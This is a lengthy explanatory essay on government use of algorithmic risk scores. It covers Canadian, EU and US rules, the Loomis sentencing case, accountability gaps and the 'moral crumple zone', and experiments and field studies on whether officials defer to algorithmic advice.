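The EU's AI Act will add duties for systems it classes as high-risk, but the claimant cannot rely on them yet. The EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an article in The National Law Review.

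### Canada's rules for systems that advise

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making applies to systems that advise officials as well as those that replace them. According to the government's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, it covers cases where an officer makes the final decision after seeing a system's score, recommendation or summary. The guide's examples include estimating the probability of fraud in a transaction and recommending that an officer deny a benefit. Software that applies an age limit from a regulation is not covered, because applying the limit requires no judgment.

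In Canada, a department must publish an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before using a system. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* lists 65 questions about risks and 41 about measures to reduce them. The result puts the system on one of four levels, with more duties at higher levels. Under the 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, a human must make the final decision at the higher levels, and qualified experts must review the system before the department uses it. The department must publish the review or a plain-language summary of it. The government amended the directive in June 2025, and the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government* lists greater transparency, stronger accountability for senior staff and better testing among the changes.

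In Canada, the claimant could expect notice that the office uses an automated system. If the system's impact level was high enough, she could also expect a plain-language explanation of how and why the office stopped her benefit. She would not have to prove that the caseworker's review was a formality. At lower impact levels, a department can instead publish a general explanation of common results. The requirement that a human make the final decision would do little to help her, because it sets no standard for how carefully that person must review the case.

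The directive requires departments to tell people about the appeals they already have, but it does not create a new one. It is an instruction within government, and the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers, decides what happens to departments that break it. It can still help people outside government indirectly, because when a department uses a supplier's proprietary software, the government must keep the right to test it and to let outside experts audit it.

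The directive does not cover some important uses. The Canada Revenue Agency is exempt, according to the guide, so a similar flag on a tax return would not trigger these duties. Programme evaluation and document drafting are also outside the directive. The guide encourages departments to follow the directive voluntarily when AI supports policy decisions, but a Canadian equivalent of the UAE's Cabinet AI Advisor would not have to comply.

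### American agencies and courts

In the United States, White House memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), tells federal agencies to adopt AI faster and to apply minimum safeguards to "high-impact" uses. These include AI whose output serves as the basis for decisions about civil rights or access to housing, credit and other programmes (ML Strategies, 2025). *Accelerating Federal AI* (Jordan, 2025), a blog post for the vendor FairNow, gives the test as whether the output is a "principal basis" for the decision. The flag in the two-minute review would probably meet this test, since the caseworker considered nothing else. If she had also interviewed the claimant, the answer would be less clear.

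*Trump Administration Revamps Guidance on Federal Use and Procurement of AI* lists seven minimum practices for these systems:

1. testing before use;
2. an impact assessment;
3. continued monitoring for poor performance and harm;
4. training for staff;
5. human oversight and accountability;
6. consistent remedies or appeals;
7. consultation and feedback.

Agencies had 365 days to document these practices. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement but must make the waiver public. If an agency cannot reduce the risks properly, it has to stop using the system.

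Mondaq's *White House Memorandum Elaborates on Prior Executive Order* adds that agencies should offer people harmed by high-impact AI timely human review and a chance to appeal. The claimant can ask for both, but a footnote in Vought's memorandum states that it creates no rights or obligations for the public, so she cannot rely on it in court to force the agency to comply. The memorandum also covers only federal agencies, so it would not bind a state benefits office.

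She could also argue that the office breached her constitutional right to due process, or fair treatment under the law. The Wisconsin Supreme Court considered such a claim about a criminal sentence in *State v. Loomis* (2016). Prosecutors believed Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied this and pleaded guilty to two less serious charges. COMPAS, a commercial risk tool, rated him high risk on all three of its scales. The trial judge ruled out probation, citing the tool, the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's record under earlier supervision. Yet the report containing the scores included a warning that they were not intended to determine whether an offender goes to prison.

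Loomis objected that he could not check the accuracy of his COMPAS scores because the company kept its method secret. An expert witness added that the judge did not know which population COMPAS had compared Loomis with. In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (FindLaw), the court allowed judges to consider the scores, but not as the determinative factor in deciding whether someone can safely stay in the community. It upheld the sentence because the trial judge had given independent reasons for it.

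*Algorithms Can Be Used In Sentencing*, in Today's General Counsel, reports that the court also ordered officials to warn judges that the method is proprietary and that nobody had validated it in Wisconsin. A judge who reads these warnings knows to be careful, but she cannot find an error from them alone.

The rule that a score must not determine the sentence is hard to enforce. The trial judge said afterwards that he would have imposed the same sentence without COMPAS. He may have been right, but nobody can rerun the hearing without the scores to check. Abrahamson, one of the judges in *State v. Eric L. Loomis*, agreed with the result in a separate opinion but emphasised that a court must put a meaningful process of reasoning on the record. An appeal court can examine a written explanation, though a judge could still write one to justify a conclusion she had taken from the score.

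The Wisconsin court relied on warnings, but an English court has been less willing to accept output it could not examine. In *Abbott v MOD*, mentioned in Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Court Gives Little Weight To Expert Evidence* (2026), the High Court gave no weight to expert evidence based on an AI tool because it could not understand how the tool had reached its results. The court did not analyse the point in detail, and rules about expert witnesses do not automatically apply to officials, but the case shows that a court can refuse to rely on a result it cannot check.

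*Loomis* was about sentencing, and a court might not extend it to benefits. If a court did, the caseworker's decision would be harder to defend than Loomis's sentence. The trial judge could point to the crime and to Loomis's record, but the caseworker had no reason for stopping the payments except the flag.

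## Who answers when an official follows a score

Several people contributed to the wrong decision in the benefits office. A programmer wrote software that confused the woman with a stranger, a manager decided which matches to flag, and a caseworker upheld the flag after two minutes. Scholars call this the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to a result that it is hard to say who is responsible. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to computing in 1996. Her example was the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. So many programmers and executives had worked on it that the responsibility of key individuals became unclear.

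Even when many people contributed to an office's decision, a court can set it aside without working out which employee was at fault. It is harder to find someone who can explain the mistake and stop it from happening again.

### Four accountability gaps

A caseworker can sign a decision that she cannot explain. If someone asks why the software flagged them, the caseworker may know only that it did. Training might not help with some tools. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) cites research which found that even experts cannot understand COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending, well. If payslips in the file contradict the flag, the caseworker can still correct the decision, but without such a contradiction she would not know what to look for.

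The manager who set the threshold influenced how every claim was handled, although officials decided the individual claims. In the earlier example of 1,000 claims, lowering the threshold from 20 to 5 per cent raised the number of correct claims flagged from 70 to 160. A tribunal can restore one claimant's payments without considering whether 5 per cent was a sensible threshold.

Moon and Guha (2026), in *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms*, use a mathematical model to show how much such rules matter when resources are scarce. Suppose an office has 50 places with a debt adviser, and it classes 30 tenants as high risk, 40 as medium risk and 100 as low risk. If it serves the categories in order, every high-risk tenant gets a place. A medium-risk tenant's chance is the number of places left divided by the size of the category:

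(50 − 30) / 40 = 0.5.

Low-risk tenants have no chance of a place. If the budget falls to 30 places, medium-risk tenants have no chance either, though their scores have not changed. The office could instead reserve a share of the places for each category. A tenant who loses out may receive an accurate account of her score, but nobody has to justify the rule to her, and correcting her file will not change the rule.

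A supplier may understand the software but keep it secret. Katyal argues in *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026, written around 2019) that courts too often defer to AI and deny defendants the source code behind the evidence against them. If the contract also excludes liability for errors, the supplier owes neither an explanation nor compensation. The office can repay the woman, but perhaps only the supplier can fix the software for the next claimant. This gap is avoidable. Canada's directive reserves the government's right to test proprietary systems, and the manufacturer of the Therac-25 faced numerous lawsuits.

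The affected person usually has to start any challenge herself. Green (2021) points out in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that a right to human intervention after an automated decision puts the burden on people whom the decision has already harmed. Many lack the knowledge or means to use that right. Wang and colleagues argue that people need access to their data, details of the model and a workable way to correct mistakes. They report that incorrect criminal records have led to incorrect COMPAS outputs, which defendants had no way to challenge. In the benefits case, the woman can formally seek a correction, but it may come late or not at all. A successful appeal may restore the missing payments but not compensate her for an eviction in the meantime.

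### Blaming the nearest human

Elish argues that when a complex automated system fails, blame tends to fall on the nearest human operator, whom she calls a moral crumple zone. A car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash, whereas the operator protects the technology by absorbing blame. She reasons that automation spreads control among designers, managers and operators, but press coverage and official reports focus on the operator, who is then blamed for events that he or she only partly controlled.

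At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room did not display the water level directly, so operators inferred it from a tank that stayed full. Believing there was enough water, they shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error, although managers had ignored a recurring problem with clogged filters. Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but objects to treating their actions as the whole cause.

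Her second case, the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009, is closer to human review in government. Under the certification rules, an autopilot counts as working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the handover goes wrong, only the pilot can be at fault under those rules. A benefits office does the same when its procedure says that the software advises and the caseworker decides. Every wrong decision then counts as the caseworker's mistake, even if the office gives her 200 flags a day.

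Green describes a similar case in Detroit, where police arrested a man because of an incorrect facial recognition match. The three companies behind the system blamed the officers, and so did the police chief, who had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time.

Elish writes about public perceptions of blame, not legal liability, and expects moral crumple zones, where a person is blamed for a system's failure, mainly soon after well-publicised accidents. The Therac-25 overdoses became public nearly two years after the first one. By then investigators had traced the fault to the manufacturer, and the press blamed the computer. Wrong benefit decisions also tend to emerge slowly, so Elish's theory does not clearly predict that caseworkers will take the blame. Following a score might even protect them if the office demands reasons only from caseworkers who depart from it.

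Nor does holding the manager responsible excuse the caseworker. She ignored the payslips, and each of them can answer for what they controlled.

### Green's case against relying on human review

Green argues that rules on human review can shift blame to frontline staff before anything has gone wrong. He surveyed 41 laws, proposals, guidance documents and other policies. Twenty restrict solely automated decisions, 14 emphasise the official's discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement. His argument has three premises and a conclusion:

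1. These policies let governments use risky tools on the assumption that a person will correct them.
2. People cannot reliably correct them.
3. The policies therefore make flawed tools look safe, and move responsibility from agency leaders and suppliers to frontline staff.
4. So an agency should have to justify a tool, and show that any human review works, before using it.

Most of the argument depends on the second premise, which Green supports with experiments and a general reason. Agencies adopt a tool because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to recognise its bad predictions, which is harder than predicting. But a caseworker who predicts worse than the software on average can still catch a mistaken identity if she has a payslip the software never processed. Green acknowledges an evaluation in Allegheny County in which staff overrode many of the tool's errors,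 and he calls the potential of better review an open empirical question. One promising method is to make officials reach a preliminary decision before they see the score.

He finds a contradiction in the *Loomis* judgment, which allowed risk scores in sentencing as long as they were not determinative. He argues that a score can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences, so there is no reason to use one that cannot change any. The court's rule can survive this objection, because a score could tip a close case alongside other reasons. The objection is stronger against the way the court upheld Loomis's own sentence, because the scores contributed nothing if the judge would have imposed the same sentence without them.

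Under Green's proposal, an agency would first publish a written justification for using a tool. Some uses would be prohibited no matter how accurate the tool is. For other uses, the tool's role would depend on how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the tool is. Trustworthiness would be judged by rigorous tests, openness about the tool's code and data, and the stakes.

| | Little need for discretion | Great need for discretion |
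|---|---|---|
| Less trustworthy tool | Mainly or only people decide, with the tool involved only where research shows a benefit | Only people decide |
| More trustworthy tool | Mainly or only the tool decides | Mainly or only people decide, with the tool involved only where research shows a benefit |

The agency would also test how people use the tool, first with members of the public and then with practitioners. Finally, the public or an elected body would approve or reject the plan. Cambridge, Massachusetts, similarly requires city departments to get the city council's approval before using surveillance technology.

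This would narrow the manager's gap because someone outside the agency could question the threshold before it affected anyone. It would help a claimant whose payments have already stopped less.

The proposal also favours existing practice. In the two mixed cases in the table, people keep deciding until research shows that the tool helps, but nobody has to show that those people decide well. If a tool would halve the number of wrongly stopped payments, delaying it for a year of tests and hearings means that some people lose payments they would otherwise have kept. Green answers that agencies can reject a tool and still pursue other reforms.

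### Against predictive optimization

Green leaves room for trustworthy tools, but Wang and colleagues doubt that many predictive systems can meet such a standard. They use the term predictive optimization for systems that use machine learning to predict individuals' future outcomes, and make decisions about those people on that basis. They raise seven objections:

1. A good prediction may not lead to a good decision.
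2. The outcome in the data differs from the one that matters, as arrests differ from crimes.
3. The people in the training data differ from the people the system will score.
4. Social outcomes are hard to predict by any method.
5. Technical changes cannot remove unequal error rates between groups.
6. A proper system of appeals uses up much of the promised savings.
7. People change their behaviour to get a better score.

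Developers built the Public Safety Assessment, an American pretrial tool, from data on 1.5 million cases. In some places that use it, violent reoffending is less than a tenth as common as in those cases, so its risk thresholds lead to too many detentions.

Error rates can differ between groups even when a score is well calibrated for each one. Suppose a tool rates each claim as having either a 10 or a 50 per cent chance of containing an overpayment, and flags those rated at 50. The ratings are accurate within each of two groups of 1,000 claimants. In group A, 100 claims are rated at 50 per cent, so the tool flags 50 of the 860 correct claims. In group B, 400 claims are rated at 50 per cent, so it flags 200 of the 740 correct claims. A claimant whose claim is correct therefore has a 27 per cent chance of being flagged in group B, compared with 6 per cent in group A.

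Wang and colleagues conclude that these systems do not deliver the accuracy, fairness and efficiency that developers promise. The 2023 draft also calls them "presumptively illegitimate", meaning that the developer or agency must justify a system before critics have to prove harm. The abstract of the 2024 journal version keeps the first conclusion but omits that phrase.

The evidence comes from a search of 387 articles, reports and web pages, which produced 47 possible examples. The researchers examined eight closely, including COMPAS and the Allegheny County tool, and found at least some evidence of every flaw in every system. But they rated the evidence as partial or circumstantial in 34 of the 56 combinations of system and flaw, often because developers disclose little information or because few researchers have studied the system. The findings are a good reason to demand proof from developers,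 but they do not establish that all eight systems do more harm than good.

A tool can also fall short of its developer's promises and still be better than a caseworker. She cannot foresee social outcomes well either, and if she judged the two groups of claimants with the same accuracy as the tool, her checks would fall on them just as unequally. Wang and colleagues partly accept this comparison and allow that a flawed system may be legitimate if every alternative would cause serious harm. But they think there are often alternatives that would not. For example, an office with too few debt advisers could hold a lottery among all tenants who meet a minimum standard of need.

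They also reject the claim by Kleinberg and colleagues that many policy problems need only a prediction, just as deciding whether to carry an umbrella needs only a forecast of rain. They found no such problem in their own analysis. Checking claims for existing overpayments falls outside their definition because it concerns a present fact, but the objections about data and appeals still apply to it.

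### The case for algorithms over human discretion

Supporters of algorithms point to the faults of human officials. Sunstein (2022), in *Governing by Algorithm*, argues that algorithms can reduce bias and eliminate noise, which is unwanted variation between decisions in similar cases. A fixed formula gives identical claims the same score, even when two caseworkers might treat them differently. Sunstein concedes that an algorithm can reproduce discrimination in its data or in the outcome it predicts.

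*The Use of Algorithms in Society* (Blog of the APA, 2023) uses research on bail by Kleinberg and colleagues to show how large the gains from algorithms could be. The strictest judges were reluctant to release defendants in general, not only the most dangerous. By choosing differently whom to jail, they could have jailed the same number of people and increased the resulting reduction in crime by 75.8 per cent, or kept the same reduction and jailed only 48.2 per cent as many.

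Coglianese and Lai (2022), in *Algorithm v. Algorithm*, argue that government already runs on the algorithms implicit in human judgment and official procedures, which are arguably more complex than digital ones and more open to abuse. The comparison also matters for accountability. If software flags a claimant because it matched her to a stranger's record, an engineer can remove that record, rerun the software and see whether the flag disappears, a test that nobody can run on a caseworker's judgment. Fixing the matching rule also protects every later claimant.

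The bail figures compare an algorithm's choices with those of judges. They don't test whether judges decide better when they see a score, so they are a better argument for replacing officials' discretion than for advising officials. Consistency also has a drawback when the rule is wrong, because the software will repeat the same mistake in every similar case, while one careless caseworker affects only her own files.

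The ability to inspect software helps only people who have access to it. Coglianese and Lehr (2018) argue in *Transparency and Algorithmic Governance* that an agency can meet demands for transparency by explaining an algorithm's purpose, design and basic functioning. That explanation might satisfy a parliamentary committee, but a claimant matched to a stranger's employment records would learn only that the software compares names with such records, not that it had confused her with someone else.

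Calo and Citron argue in *The Automated Administrative State* that agencies' legitimacy depends on faith in their expertise. An office that has its powers because its staff understand the work weakens its claim to those powers when it relies on a tool that nobody there understands. Coglianese (2021), in *Administrative Law in the Automated State*, thinks that responsible use of machine learning might instead serve expertise and democratic accountability better than present practice does.

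The two sides' practical recommendations overlap. Coglianese and Lai want officials to consider each use separately and ask whether it would bring demonstrable improvements. Green also wants evidence before adoption, but he would require public approval as well and would leave decisions with people where the evidence is missing.

Both tests are harder to apply to policy analysis. In a post on the University of Oxford Faculty of Law Blogs (2017), Coglianese and Lehr consider "regulating by robot", in which an algorithm chooses among possible rules for an agency to adopt. The agency could not observe how the rejected rules would have worked.

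### The facts these arguments need

Some of the disagreement is about values, such as how many honest claimants an office may inconvenience to find one overpayment. The rest is about whether officials defer to scores, whether their review misses errors, and whether outsiders can inspect the systems.

A good test of deference gives officials outputs that the researcher knows to be wrong, along with enough information to notice the errors, because agreement alone does not show deference. Frequent overrides would not refute Green, since he argues that people often override outputs they should have followed.

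To judge review, researchers must count both the errors officials catch and the correct outputs they overturn. Of the 100 flagged claims in the earlier example, 70 were correct and 30 contained an overpayment. Suppose caseworkers clear 40 of the correct claims but also 10 of those with overpayments. Their review cuts the number of people who wrongly lose their payments from 70 to 30. Green could object that 30 is too many for a safeguard meant to make the tool acceptable. Sunstein could ask whether a higher threshold would have spared as many people while missing fewer overpayments.

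Contracts and record-keeping, as well as the software, affect whether anyone can inspect a system. An office that deletes the data behind last year's flags cannot reproduce them, even if its formula fits on one page.

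## Experiments on whether people defer to algorithms

Experiments can distinguish deference from independent agreement because the researcher controls the advice. If one group sees an algorithm's score and another sees no advice, the difference between their decisions shows the effect of getting advice, but a human expert's advice might have had the same effect. To isolate the effect of the algorithm itself, researchers need to give the second group the same advice from a person.

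### Advice that conflicts with other evidence

*Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision-Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2022) reports three survey experiments in the Netherlands that compared how people respond to advice from an algorithm and from human experts. Participants acted as board members of a secondary school that had hired three teachers for a trial period and could keep only two. For each teacher, they saw a short written evaluation by a personnel officer and a score from 1 to 10 that predicted future performance. The researchers told about half of the participants that a machine-learning algorithm had produced the score, and the rest that consultants had. Both groups read that the score was 95 per cent accurate.

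The scores were always 4, 6 and 8. The teacher with a 4 always had a positive or mixed written evaluation, and the teacher with the negative evaluation had a higher score. Anyone who dismissed the teacher with a 4 was therefore following the score against the written evidence. The researchers took the idea from the case of Sarah Wysocki, an American teacher who lost her job because of an algorithmic score despite her good record.

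Members of the public took part in the first two studies. They could plausibly face such a decision, since Dutch school boards include parents and other volunteers. The participants in the third study were civil servants from ministries, municipalities, the police and other public bodies. The table shows how many participants dismissed the teacher with the lowest score.

| Participants | Score from an algorithm | Score from consultants |
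|---|---|---|
| 605 citizens | 11.5% | 11.9% |
| 904 citizens | 10.8% | 9.5% |
| 1,345 civil servants | 4.8% | 8.6% |

Most people relied on the written evaluation. Among citizens, the source of the score made almost no difference. Civil servants followed the algorithm less often than they followed the consultants, and a gap that large would rarely arise by chance (p = 0.006).

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc report no automation bias, but they tested for a narrow form of it, in which people trust an algorithm more than a human expert when the same evidence contradicts both. About one citizen in nine followed the algorithm against the written evaluation. The two citizen samples together were large enough to detect a difference of about five percentage points, so a smaller one could have gone unnoticed.

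The results also do not show that the participants chose well, because the scenario has no correct answer. Someone who believes that a score is 95 per cent accurate has a good reason to prefer it to a few lines from a personnel officer, so the participants may have given the score too little weight.

### Following advice more readily about some people

The second and third studies also tested selective adherence. For some participants, the lowest-scoring teacher had a typical Dutch surname, and for the others she was called El Amrani, a common surname among Dutch citizens of Moroccan background. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc analysed only the 792 citizens and 1,203 civil servants of Dutch descent.

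Citizens dismissed the low-scoring teacher in 12.3 per cent of cases when she had the Moroccan surname and 8.6 per cent when she had a Dutch one. Civil servants showed the opposite pattern, dismissing her in 5.0 per cent of cases when she had the Moroccan surname and 8.3 per cent when she had a Dutch one. The next table shows the results separately for the two sources of advice.

| Participants | Algorithm, Dutch surname | Algorithm, Moroccan surname | Consultants, Dutch surname | Consultants, Moroccan surname |
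|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens | 10.6% | 11.6% | 6.2% | 12.9% |
| Civil servants | 5.9% | 2.7% | 10.7% | 7.1% |

The finding about citizens is fragile because it depends on the choice of statistical test. It is significant at the usual threshold on a one-sided test (p = 0.042), which checks for a difference only in the predicted direction, but not on the more common two-sided test (p = 0.083). The one-sided test is legitimate because the researchers had registered their prediction in advance.

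Most of the difference also comes from citizens who thought consultants had produced the score. Among those who thought it came from an algorithm, the surname changed the dismissal rate by only one percentage point. This contrast could be due to chance (p = 0.147), so Alon-Barkat and Busuioc reasonably conclude that they found no evidence of a difference between algorithms and people. Even so, the study is only weak evidence that citizens use an algorithm's advice selectively.

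The civil servants answered in February 2021, weeks after the Dutch government resigned over a scandal in which tax authorities used a discriminatory algorithm to flag childcare benefit claims. A third of them mentioned the case when asked for an example of an algorithm in government. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the scandal made them wary of both algorithms and discrimination. One result supports the idea that it made them wary of algorithms. Among the 498 civil servants who had not known that public bodies use algorithms, 6.9 per cent followed the algorithm and 8.8 per cent followed the consultants, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

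It is harder to establish that the scandal made the civil servants more cautious. A panel linked to the government had invited them, so they may have given the answer that looked fair. Their training may also have made them less prejudiced than the public. Without a group of civil servants who answered before the scandal, nobody can separate these explanations or tell how long any new caution lasted.

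### Scores that change how people weigh risk

A score can influence a decision even if the official never defers to it. *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* (Green and Chen, 2021) divides a decision into two steps. A judge first estimates the risk that a defendant will miss court or commit a crime, then weighs that risk against other aims, such as the defendant's liberty. Supporters of risk scores assume that a score improves the judge's estimate without changing how likely she is to detain someone at a given level of perceived risk. If that likelihood also changes, the court has in effect adopted a different detention policy without anyone deciding to do so.

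Green and Chen recruited 2,140 Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to make simulated decisions about pretrial release or government loans for home improvements. Algorithmic risk scores made participants' predictions more accurate but also changed how they weighed risk when making decisions. In the pretrial cases, people who saw scores reacted more strongly to increases in perceived risk, which widened the racial gap in detention by 1.9 per cent. In the loan cases, they became more cautious at every level of perceived risk and gave out 8.3 per cent less aid. For example, an applicant whom participants thought 20 per cent likely to default was less likely to get a loan when a score was shown.

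According to the trade publication Government Technology, the participants did not seem to realise that their thinking had changed. Human review is poorly suited to finding such a shift, because each score may be accurate and each decision defensible. Counting overrides would miss it too, so an auditor would have to compare decisions about equally risky people made with and without the tool.

Green and Chen describe an experiment in which 340 judges passed simulated sentences. Seeing a risk assessment made the judges more likely to imprison a poor defendant and less likely to imprison a well-off one. The experiment recorded only their decisions, so it doesn't show whether the assessment changed their estimates of risk, the weight they gave to risk, or both.

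Green and Chen had already found signs of selective adherence in two 2019 studies. According to Alon-Barkat and Busuioc's summary, lay participants relied more on a risk score when it was high for a black defendant or low for a white one. Neither study had a group that received human advice, so they cannot show whether people would have treated an expert's opinion the same way.

### Whether people correct the machine

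Some experiments compare the advice with a known outcome. In *Human Decision Making with Machine Assistance* (2019), Grgić-Hlača, Engel and Gummadi gave lay participants short descriptions of 50 real defendants from Broward County, Florida. For each defendant, participants predicted whether the person would commit another crime within two years, then saw a computer program's prediction and could change their answer. The researchers told them that the program was right for 68 per cent of defendants.

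The advice had a small effect, mostly by moving people towards predicting no new crime. The effect may have been small partly because participants committed to an answer before they saw the program's, an order Green considers promising for real offices. Participants may also have had little to gain from the advice. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues cite research in which groups of laypeople predicted reoffending about as accurately as COMPAS, the commercial tool used in the *Loomis* case.

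In two further studies, the researchers tried to get people to use the advice more. Telling participants after every case what the defendant had actually done did not make them more likely to follow the program, even when its early predictions were mostly correct. Paying them for correct answers made no difference either. They followed the advice more only when the researchers paid them to follow it. If an office rewards staff for agreeing with its software, or makes disagreeing slow and troublesome, those incentives may influence staff more than the wish to be right.

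In other experiments, reported in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024), participants judged defendants in simulated criminal cases with help from a supposed AI system. Incorrect help did influence their judgments.

Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, tested whether people notice the worst errors. Their 292 participants, many of them students in Zurich, predicted the percentile ranks of 20 American pupils in a national maths test. They could choose recommendations from a statistical model or from an earlier participant. The researchers selected almost identical recommendations from the two sources and told everyone that the sources were equally accurate on average. One group of 108 had to submit the recommendation unchanged, and the other 184 could adjust it.

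The second group adjusted 63 per cent of the recommendations, but the changes made their predictions slightly worse. They were wrong by 18.0 percentiles on average, compared with 17.4 in the group that could not make changes. They also adjusted the least accurate quarter of recommendations less often than the rest (60 per cent compared with 64 per cent), and by less when they did (9.6 percentiles compared with 11.3).

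Sele and Chugunova also report a mild form of automation bias. Participants were as likely to adjust the model's advice as the human's, but when they did, they changed the model's advice by about one percentile less.

The failure to catch large errors has a simpler explanation than deference. Participants were given the same nine facts about each pupil as the model, including favourite subject and family background. The model is likely to make its largest errors when those facts are misleading, as with a gifted pupil who has an unpromising profile, and the same facts mislead a human reader. Participants had no other evidence about the pupil, unlike the caseworker in the earlier example, who had payslips that contradicted the fraud flag. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence that people ignore signs of error than that review achieves little when the reviewer has only the same information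 as the system.

### Scores in real admissions decisions

*Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) studied experienced staff making real decisions. In 2022, admissions officers at a highly selective American university saw a score from 1 to 10 beside each of 19,545 applications. The score indicated how likely the applicant was to be admitted, based on past decisions. The researchers built two models, one from one year of applications and the other from two. The models were about equally accurate overall but gave different scores to 73 per cent of applicants. For each applicant, the researchers chose at random which model's score the officers saw.

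The experiment tests whether an applicant's chances depend on the arbitrary choice between two equally good models. The officers saw one score and no indication of how uncertain it was, so the experiment does not test whether a warning about uncertainty would change their decisions.

Let H be the higher of an applicant's two scores and L the lower. Let Y(H) equal 1 if the university would admit the applicant after seeing H, and 0 if it would not, with Y(L) defined in the same way. The average effect of showing the higher score, which the researchers call algorithmic sensitivity, is

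AS = E[Y(H) − Y(L)].

The random choice of model makes it possible to estimate this average. Among the 14,305 applicants whose score depended on the model, getting the higher score raised the chance of admission by an estimated 0.42 percentage points. This estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero (p = 0.21), and the data rule out an effect much larger than one percentage point.

Of the applicants whose two scores differed, about 4.0 per cent got in when officers saw the lower score and 4.4 per cent when they saw the higher. The experiment cannot exclude an effect of one percentage point, which would be small for a typical decision but would improve an applicant's chances by about a quarter at a university that rejects almost everyone. In 45 per cent of these cases the scores were only one step apart, and an officer could sensibly ignore a difference between 6 and 7. But if officers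 were relying heavily on the scores, the effect should have grown consistently as the gap between the scores widened, and it did not.

The university used the scores to help officers decide where to focus, and did not admit or reject anyone on a score alone. Officers also read recommendation letters, which the models had not processed. Lee and colleagues cannot tell whether the officers gave the scores little weight or used them but discounted small differences. Every applicant had a score, so the experiment also cannot show whether introducing scores changed the officers' standards, as it did for Green and Chen's participants.

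### Why the results differ

The choice of participants is one likely reason for the differences. *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions and its Analysis* (2021) cautions that people recruited online are not representative of experts, and that they usually make predictions, whereas experts make decisions. But professionals are not necessarily better at using advice. Green and Chen cite evidence that judges share many of the public's biases, and that experts use algorithmic forecasts less effectively than laypeople do.

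Professionals often have information that a model lacks. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi give the examples of a defendant's remorse or a gang tattoo, which a judge may notice but a risk tool does not record. Such details can justify an override or mislead the judge. The participants in Zurich had only the model's own data, so details of this kind could not affect their decisions.

The stakes in most of these experiments were low. A participant in Zurich could earn a bonus of at most 15 Swiss francs for an accurate prediction, whereas a caseworker's decision can leave a family without money, and she may be held responsible for it. Higher stakes might make her study the file more carefully, but they might also make her follow the score if she expects less blame for a mistake that began with the software's score.

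Feedback on a system's accuracy could also affect deference. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc note that automation bias is well documented in aviation and healthcare, where people routinely use reliable equipment, and they expect deference in government to grow as officials gain experience of accurate systems. Feedback did not increase reliance in the Florida experiments, but the program there was wrong about a third of the time, so its users had little reason to trust it more. Officials could come to rely more on a fraud model that had been right for months.

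The surveys gave participants almost no workload. Each Dutch participant made one decision about three teachers, with all the evidence in one small table, so following the score saved hardly any effort. A caseworker with a long queue can save much more time by following a score instead of opening the payslips. The admissions officers faced a rising number of applications and still showed no clear sign of following the scores, but their procedure gave them other material to read and the authority to use it.

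None of the surveys could reproduce months of routine. Participants made 20 predictions in Zurich and 50 in the Florida experiments. After checking several hundred correct flags, a caseworker may stop looking for the wrong one, or a single bad mistake may make her distrust the software for years. To find out, researchers would have to follow officials over a long period and insert errors for them to catch. They could not do this with real claimants, because a false flag might stop someone's payments. Lee and colleagues faced a similar problem. They considered it unethical to show officers deliberately unfavourable scores, so they used two equally good models. An office could instead mix invented claims into its caseworkers' queues, plant errors in the scores, and include evidence of those errors in the files.

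## Field studies of judges who receive risk scores

The best field evidence on officials and risk scores comes from courts, partly because courts record whether a released defendant returns for his hearing and whether the police arrest him again. Some courts also assign cases to judges roughly at random, so researchers can compare judges who faced similar defendants.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude from their review of this research that risk tools have so far had at most modest effects on judges' decisions. This may be because the tools predict too poorly to be useful, because they predict no better than judges do, or because judges make little use of good advice.

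### How well the tools predict

The tools predict better than chance but make many mistakes. The six American pretrial tools mentioned earlier had AUC values between 0.64 and 0.73, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also summarise a systematic review of nine tools used in sentencing. The values range from 0.42, which is worse than guessing, to 0.82. In studies of more than 500 people, the range is 0.57 to 0.75, so chance in small samples probably explains some of the extremes. An older analysis of 68 studies from 13 countries found averages of 0.66 for offending in general, 0.72 for violent offending and 0.74 for sexual offending.

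Most studies count a new arrest or conviction as reoffending, so local policing affects the results. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi have more confidence in studies of missed hearings, because courts notice absences themselves, without relying on the police. They don't think the evidence can establish which tool predicts best, or how well a tool would work outside the place where researchers tested it.

More advanced methods may not help much. Machine learning helps most with data such as images, sound and text, whereas a pretrial tool typically uses a few facts about age, criminal history and current charges. Simulations comparing machine learning with older methods of predicting crime have given mixed results. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found only one advanced system in real use, at Pennsylvania's parole board.

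### Whether an algorithm can beat judges

Researchers who compare a risk tool with judges face the problem of selective labels, because nobody sees how jailed defendants would have behaved if released. They must also account for decisions based on more than predicted risk, such as jailing a low-risk offender as punishment.

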